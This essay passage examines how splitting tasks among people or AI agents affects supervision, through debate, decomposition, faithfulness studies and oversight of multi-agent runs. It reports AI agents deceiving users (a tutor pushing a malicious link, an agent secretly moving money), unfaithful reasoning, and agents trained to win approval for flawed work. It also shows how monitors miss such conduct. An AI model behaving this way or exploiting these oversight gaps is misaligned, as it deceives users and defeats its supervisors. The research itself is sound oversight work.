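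Searching for misfiled amendments could itself be split into questions such as "Does anything in folder 41 change clause 9 of an agreement dated 3 March 2021?" A person can answer that in minutes without seeing contract 12. Checking each of the 60 contracts against each of the other 59 folders takes 3,540 questions, which is tedious for people but feasible for models. If a cap could depend on two other documents at once, the number would exceed 100,000. So there is a good way to split the review, but only someone who already suspects that an amendment could be in the wrong folder would think of it.

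### One step of an argument about a film

Ought (2020) tested local judgment and recombination with human participants. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim. In its longest form, the argument had several subclaims, each with supporting quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

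Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step. The claim passed only if every step passed, so one weak step was enough to reject it. Ought analyzed 49 arguments with a total of 2,722 judgments:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
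| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Each row used a different rule for accepting a step. Ought chose these rules after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. Under another plausible rule, accuracy with subclaims fell to 55%. Ought doesn't claim that longer arguments did better than short ones, and judges of the longer ones sometimes saw more text. The results show that people who see only one step can sometimes spot a bad argument, but they are weak evidence that checking steps this way would be a reliable method of supervision.

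The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers well. Elsewhere the review mentions that one of them has graduated from college. Write S for the claim, q for the quote and t for the full text of the review. Ought describes cases like this as

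P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The quote is genuine and supports the claim, but the rest of the review cancels that support, just as the amendment cancels clause 9. The second expert knew this but could answer only with short quotes, and the evidence was spread across a text of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Ought studied the errors under a looser rule than the one in the table's last row. The looser rule let nine false claims through, and in eight of those cases the judges did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing. Ought suggests letting the second expert explain an objection in words, which would probably have helped in the case of the activists.

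The method also rejected true claims. A critic can praise a film by describing its scenes for a paragraph without calling it good. No single sentence shows that the critic liked it, so the argument has no strong quote to support it. Larger trees might represent such evidence, but Ought hasn't shown that they do.

### Ten minutes per programmer

In the film experiment, an expert who had read everything split the task. Ought also explored having the workers split it themselves. Ought (2018) describes Relay, an app for studying how people divide a problem when they aren't required to use a tree of questions.

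In relay programming, the first player has ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming puzzle, then sends notes to a second player, who also has ten minutes. The relay continues until someone solves the puzzle. In one puzzle, players must find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself.

A participant later recalled making the most progress when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that required no understanding of the whole problem. Other problems came with ten pages of notes about failed attempts, which took the full ten minutes to read. If each player's notes take one minute to read, the eleventh player has no time left to work.

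This is one person's memory, so it isn't evidence of how often the method succeeds. It also overstates the difficulty for language models, which can read ten pages in seconds. But a model still has to work out what to do next from the notes, and the handoff experiments described earlier show that it can fail at this even when the notes are complete.

### Book summaries

Some tasks can be split almost mechanically. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarize books by summarizing short passages, then summarizing groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A person could check a low-level summary against its passage without reading the rest of the book. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this as an approach for tasks that are easy to decompose.

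Even a book can't be split perfectly into independent parts. In a detective novel, a remark in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 30. Someone who checks the summary of chapter 2 has no reason to object if it leaves the remark out. Every summary could then accurately reflect the text it was made from, while the summary of the whole book omits how the detective solved the case.

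### Decomposition and faithful reasoning

Checking a model's steps is useful only if the steps led to its answer. A model can write a sensible argument but reach its conclusion for some other reason, perhaps because the user hinted at it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model got its answer.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of getting a model to reason:

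- ordinary step-by-step reasoning in one context
- reasoning as a list of subquestions and answers, also in one context
- factored decomposition, in which a separate instance answers each subquestion without seeing the original question

For example, to find out whether the band The Shins is older than Paramore, one instance gives the year The Shins formed (1996) and another gives the year Paramore formed (2004). The model then receives both answers along with the original question.

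The model used the same base as Claude 1.3 and answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Since nobody can read a model's true reasons, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used indirect tests. They inserted a mistake into the reasoning or cut it short to see whether the answer changed. They also added misleading hints that the model never mentioned in its reasoning.

| Measure | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
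|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (higher means more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when every example has the answer "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

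Separate contexts gave the best result on every faithfulness test, though the gain in the last row is small and probably noise. The reason is clearest in the row about the user's suggestion. An instance that sees only a question about when a band formed can't be swayed by what the user thinks the final answer is. The instance that combines the answers does see the suggestion, which may be why it still has some effect. Writing subquestions in a single context made the model easier to sway on this test.

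Using separate contexts reduced accuracy somewhat. The model got 79.7% right when it answered immediately after seeing a few examples, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, then repeated it instead of fixing it. A model whose reasoning is faithful, meaning that its answer depends on its steps, will also more often give a wrong answer when one of those steps is wrong.

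This is an old result about one old model, and it may not hold for current models, which companies train to reason at length. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggested that training a model to decompose questions might remove the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. The basic mechanism should still apply, because a hint can't influence an instance that never receives it.

### Knowledge that takes months to acquire

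One objection to splitting is that some questions require concepts nobody can learn in 15 minutes. A student who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually spent weeks on the earlier chapters. In that time she has developed a sense of which methods work, and she couldn't write much of it down. A tree of people who have never opened the book would have to replace that sense with written notes, and each of them would have to find and understand the relevant notes in a few minutes.

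In principle, the tree could work through the book definition by definition. This might take an enormous number of steps, but supporters of amplification don't intend to run the full tree. They expect the trained model to learn shortcuts. Current language models also start with far more mathematical knowledge than the person in the thought experiment.

Both replies make the tree more capable but less useful for supervision. If a model solves a subproblem with an intuition that took the equivalent of months to form, the person checking that step lacks the intuition and may not be able to tell whether the step is right.

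### If splitting is easy, why are companies inefficient?

Companies already try to solve large problems by dividing them among people who each see a small part. This works well on production lines and in markets where many firms make interchangeable parts. But in much other work, each additional person contributes less, and coordination takes up more of everyone's time. Skeptics conclude that people don't know how to split problems in general. A plan that relies on splitting every subproblem in turn could fail if nobody can divide just one of them.

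Christiano and colleagues anticipated the comparison and gave three reasons why copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees. Collaboration only has to help a little, since a team that is 10% better than one copy can still teach X something. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to allow parallel work. The copies also have no careers to advance or rivals to undermine.

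The last point is probably the most important, because economists attribute many organizational inefficiencies to conflicting interests. But a startup with 20 people who all want the same thing still has coordination problems, since people find it hard to know how much work a request will make for a colleague or which detail a colleague needs. The reader of contract 41 has no conflicting interest either, and still doesn't report the amendment.

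A very large tree could also favor persuasive mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 of the million instances at the bottom returns a false but alarming message, such as a claim that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. Each instance above has to decide what to pass on, and these 100 alarming messages are more likely to get through. The answers that reach the top may then be the most persuasive ones, even if every instance is trying to help. Regular experiments would weed out some of these mistakes, where experiments are possible. The artificial tasks that Christiano and colleagues used don't test for this problem, because the answers were short codes that couldn't persuade anyone.

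The comparison with companies is a good reason to doubt that splitting works for every problem, but a weaker reason to doubt that it works for any particular problem, such as the contract review, where someone can look for a good way to divide the work and test it.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An argument can also be wrong even though every step looks fine. Suppose a debater defends a false claim with a 1,000-step argument. One step is flawed, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the claim is false, but it has to pick one step to attack, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the flawed one. If it picks a valid step, the judge sides with the dishonest debater. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020, and it is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

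The judge doesn't make a mistake about any single step, but small doubts add up when the steps are combined. If each of 1,000 steps is 99.9% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound, like the 1,000-step job described earlier. The rule in Ought's film experiment would accept this argument because it rejects a claim only if some step looks weak.

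Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 proposal, lets the opponent challenge an argument without finding the mistake in it. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In an argument with 1,000 steps, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99.9% and point out that the conclusion still isn't reliable.

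The theory behind this proposal assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The argument above isn't stable. If each step were 99.99% likely to be right instead of 99.9%, the chance that all of them are right would be 90% instead of 37%, and no judge can reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99% for a single step. A true claim whose only known argument is this fragile would be hard to defend, so the proposal only partly solves the problem.

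### Research without clear criteria

Both kinds of debate are easiest to apply when a claim follows logically from its parts. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI agents could do most of the research needed to show that the next AI system is safe, with people checking the results. Claims in this kind of research often don't follow logically from their parts. The group works at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and includes Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate.

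Much of AI safety research consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Splitting such a task may produce subtasks that are also fuzzy, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model is to a much larger one. Experts may disagree about this, but existing proposals assume that one person can judge each part correctly. Bowkis and colleagues add that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that nobody knows how often this is true of safety research.

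Training can make checks of individual parts less reliable. If people reward an agent for work they approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Checking smaller parts doesn't remove this problem, because the agent then learns to get each part approved.

The other difficulty is combining evidence that isn't independent. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that would make them all misleading, the probability that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. A judge who reads one paper can't see what it shares with the other nine, so this information has to come from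 somewhere else in the tree. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing proposal handles such correlations satisfactorily.

This is an argument about one demanding use, not an experiment. The paper suggests tests that could settle parts of it. One is to give non-experts tasks that a specialist can grade, and see whether a method of splitting brings their judgments closer to the specialist's. Another is to have agents write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research found, so that people have less evidence to combine.

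### When each expert can only rule something out

Some questions can't be split into parts that add up to an answer, but several people may each know something about the answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say confidently that it isn't the heart. Yin and colleagues use judgments of this kind to measure how often an AI system is right, without needing anyone who can answer the questions.

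The method assumes multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For each question, the software picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is correct. With four options, the specialist says yes about a quarter of the time, which identifies the right answer. Otherwise, the specialist rules out one wrong option.

Let A be the system's true accuracy and q the share of the ruled-out options that the system avoided. When the system is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the ruled-out one is equally likely to be any of them, so it avoids that option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). This gives

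q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a system avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its accuracy is about 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Counting every avoided option as a correct answer would give 90%.

A rejection contains less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. To estimate accuracy as precisely as n full answers would, it takes

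n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

rejections. For a system that is right 70% of the time on four options, about 386 rejections are as good as 100 answers. Yin and colleagues tried the method on financial and medical questions, and also used the estimates to improve an AI system automatically.

The method avoids the splitting problem because no specialist needs to understand the whole question, and the formula combines their answers. But it requires a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is correct, and specialists who don't make mistakes in their own field. It measures a system's average accuracy over many questions. A hospital could use it to choose between two diagnostic systems, but for a particular patient the hospital would learn only that one diagnosis is wrong, unless the specialist happens to confirm one.

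## What a supervisor of a running system can see

Someone supervising agents at work has to judge the current run from whatever she has time to read, whereas a hospital comparing two diagnostic systems can collect judgments for months. Suppose a lawyer supervises the 200 agents reading the larger manufacturer's contracts. She could look at the final total, the orchestrator's summary, or the traces of all the agents.

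Suppose each reader's trace has 20,000 tokens, not counting the contracts it read. At 3.5 characters per token, that is about 12,000 words. If the lawyer reads 200 words a minute, one trace takes her an hour and all 200 take 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. If the agents work in parallel and finish within an hour, she will still be reading the first trace when they are done.

| View | What it shows | What it hides | Reading time |
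|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The total the manufacturer could owe | How the agents got it, and anything else they did | Seconds |
| Orchestrator's summary (600 words) | The plan, the main findings and the problems the orchestrator noticed | Whatever the reports left out or the orchestrator didn't mention | 3 minutes |
| All 200 traces | The agents' messages, written reasoning and tool calls | Links between traces, unless she remembers both ends | 200 hours |

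Reading the contracts as well would take another 500 hours. She could save time by reading 20 traces picked at random, but there is only about a 1% chance that they would include the traces of both the agent that read contract 12 and the agent that read contract 41.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, relate this problem to the span of control, a management term for the number of workers one manager can handle. They consider it crucial to know how many agents an expert can oversee reliably without tiring, and expect the number to depend on the task. They recommend monitoring the process as well as the outcome when a task is long or critical. But they warn that an agent's written reasoning isn't always faithful, so even a supervisor who reads every trace may be wrong about why the agent acted.

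### Purpose, total effect and consistency

Some facts about a run aren't in any single reader's trace. One is the run's purpose, since a brief that asks for liability caps could belong to a takeover, a lawsuit or an insurance renewal. Another is the total effect. If each reader may spend $40 on a paid company register, they can all stay within their limits and together spend $8,000, much of it on the same records. Inconsistencies also show only when traces are compared, as when some readers count late-payment penalties as damages and others don't. Parts that each look harmless can also add up to a harmful whole, so a supervisor needs to look at them together.

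Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well not have the agent. If she only reviews overall patterns, she may notice a problem after the harm is done. It is reasonable for the agent to decline one student's meeting request because the leader's week is full, but if it does this to every student for a month, it has changed how she runs her group.

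They explain the difference with a self-driving car. The car may brake, merge and yield correctly throughout a trip and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. It makes each maneuver for an immediate reason, while the plan concerns the whole trip.

They propose doing more of the supervision before and after the run. The person in charge sets rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then inspects what happened after the run and revises them. This depends on foresight, as a good brief does. The argument is philosophical, and they don't test it.

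### When the split removes the question

A supervisor without time to check everything could have a model divide the checking and give her only the parts it is unsure about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* as part of a search for complementarity, meaning that people and a model do better together than either does alone. Their 1,886 questions covered facts, reasoning, long texts and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The model was GPT-5-mini, and the people were paid online raters, not experts.

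On the 952 test questions in the main analysis, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 77.8%. Choosing between them by their stated confidence scored only 69.3%, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain over the model alone from chance.

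The test of delegation used questions on which the model was least confident:

1. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, about nine on average. It answered each one and stated its confidence.
2. A rater had to answer the subtasks where that confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of them, and could correct the others.
3. GPT-5-mini combined the answers into a final one.

The table shows the accuracy of majority votes on the 122 test questions.

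| Source of the questions | Number | People alone | With delegated subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench (mostly reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
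| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 57.1% | 0% | 85.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 16.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

Delegation helped where a question had separate parts. The FACTS questions required chains of lookups, such as finding a politician who joined a council in the year of some other event. The model was unsure about nearly half of these subtasks, and raters could search the web for each one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the improvement came from two questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about textiles. On QuALITY, the model answered 99.5% of the subtasks itself and the final score was the same as the model's, so the result provides little evidence about what human raters can add.

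The science questions required raters to consider several constraints at once. In some cases the model answered every subtask confidently and was still wrong, and nothing in the final step could detect the error. Part of the drop may come from the test, because the correct answer was always the first option and unassisted raters chose that option unusually often.

People alone answered 9 of the 17 deception questions correctly, and the model answered 14. With delegation, they got none right. Xu and colleagues' introduction calls this a gain of zero points, but their detailed results show accuracy falling to zero.

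Raters were supposed to decide whether an assistant's behavior was suspicious. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks about gardening, including weeds, ground cover and how to keep cats away. In another case, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model confidently answered all 14 subtasks, which covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none was about whether the agent was doing anything suspicious. For Web of Lies, the model at least checked the false claim, but it didn't check whether the assistant was being deceptive.

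Guessing "yes" or "no" would get about half of these questions right, so a score of zero means the combined answers probably didn't address the question at all. Sending only uncertain subtasks to people couldn't fix this, because on the full set of deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, changed the procedure so that the model first states the overall objective and explains how each subtask relates to it. Accuracy on SHADE-Arena no longer collapsed. Individual raters were right 56.0% of the time alone and 68.6% with delegation. However, Shi and colleagues also changed the model and the interface, and they can't show that raters were randomly assigned to the two conditions. The added context may therefore account for only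 part of the difference.

In their larger study, with 3,957 questions, delegation went with a small rise in the overall accuracy of three-person committees, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Gemini, the model in this test, got wrong by itself, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The assisted raters were worse at catching the model's mistakes, which is a supervisor's main job.

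One reason may be that raters mostly reviewed the model's work. On a set of questions about culture, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. In another case, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a worried user. All three unassisted raters chose the reply that the user had preferred. The three with delegation saw subquestions with answers already filled in that favored the other reply, and all three chose that one. An orchestrator's summary could have a similar effect on a supervisor who reads it before looking at any evidence.

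People's independent judgment is still useful. When they worked without assistance, their errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60).

### Who authorized it, and who could have known

Suppose a supplier complains about an email from one of the readers. The lawyers had banned all contact with suppliers, but one of the briefs in the chain of delegation left out the ban.

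Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility can become so diffuse in such a chain that nobody can say who is at fault. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. If every agent in a long chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding near the top can pass through all of them.

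To assign responsibility, an investigator has to find out who authorized the email and who could have known that it would break the ban. That takes several kinds of record:

| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Who allowed the reader to send email, and until when | Whether this email was within the lawyers' instructions |
| Briefs at every level | Where the ban disappeared | Whether an agent that received the ban took it into account |
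| Each agent's inputs and actions | What it had read when it acted, and what it did | Which facts it would have needed |
| Signed reports | Which agent sent a report, and that nobody altered it | Whether the report is true or complete |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a signed credential that records an agent's permissions. It names the agent, the person who owns it, what the agent may do and for how long. For example, Alice might allow an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. The credential shows who authorized a trade, but it doesn't limit the combined effect of several agents. If Alice signs one for each of 200 agents, together they can trade $10 million without any of them exceeding its permission.

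Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent should pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, so an investigator would first look for whoever gave the reader an email tool.

Whether an agent could have known that the email would break the ban depends on what that agent had received. If the ban was in the middle agent's brief but not in the reader's, only the middle agent could have known. The lawyers knew about the ban but may not have known that the readers could send email.

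Collecting these records is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A may not have the right to inspect C, and B might want to keep its supplier secret. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed summary, for instance that the subtask is complete, with a quality score of 0.87. A then monitors how well B supervises C, perhaps with a third party certifying B's checks. But A sees only what B chose to measure. For example, the agent that read contract 41 could get a high score for accurately reporting that the contract doesn't limit liability.

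The missing amendment is also a problem for provenance records, which show where a result came from. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, includes provenance among the problems that arise because agents work out what to do while they run. An investigator can read an ordinary program to see which steps it had to follow, but an agent's plan doesn't exist until it starts work. For contract 12, a provenance record would correctly trace the total to the reader's report and then to clause 9, but it would omit the amendment, which never contributed to the total. To find the amendment, the investigator would have to look for things that agents had read but not passed on.

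She might then discover that no agent could have known that the cap was gone. The agents had only distributed knowledge of it, and the fault was in the briefs or in how somebody divided the files. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who puts an agent to work is answerable for what it does, meaning that she owes the people affected an explanation. She owes it even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. One objection is that whether she has anything to explain depends on luck. Two law firms could write equally careful briefs, and only the one with a misfiled amendment would have a wrong total to explain.

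### Easier steps and a harder whole

Small contexts make each step easier to inspect. A reader's trace starts with a brief describing the agent's task, and a person can read the whole trace in an hour. A single agent that did all the work might leave a trace in which any step could depend on something thousands of pages earlier. Splitting the task also puts more of the communication in writing. When one agent passes a finding to another, the supervisor can read the message, whereas a model with two documents in context can combine them without writing down how.

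But a supervisor can see the purpose of the work more easily in a single agent's trace, because the original request is at the start. A single agent is also more likely to use the same definition of damages throughout. With 200 agents, the reports of any of 19,900 pairs could conflict, and a supervisor who reads one report at a time has to remember the others to notice a conflict.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until somebody can check every result. That works for questions like whether a quotation is accurate. The deception tests show how it can fail. A person could easily have checked the subtasks about spreadsheet columns, but nobody asked about the stolen money. At least one check therefore has to cover the whole original request.

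For the larger manufacturer, the lawyers could require one line of about 20 words for each of the 1,400 contracts, giving the contract's date, its cap and any other agreement it mentions. The supervisor could read all 28,000 words in less than two and a half hours. If the readers wrote these lines as required, the list would include both the contract of 3 March 2021 and the document that changes it. It would still miss any kind of link that nobody had thought to ask for.
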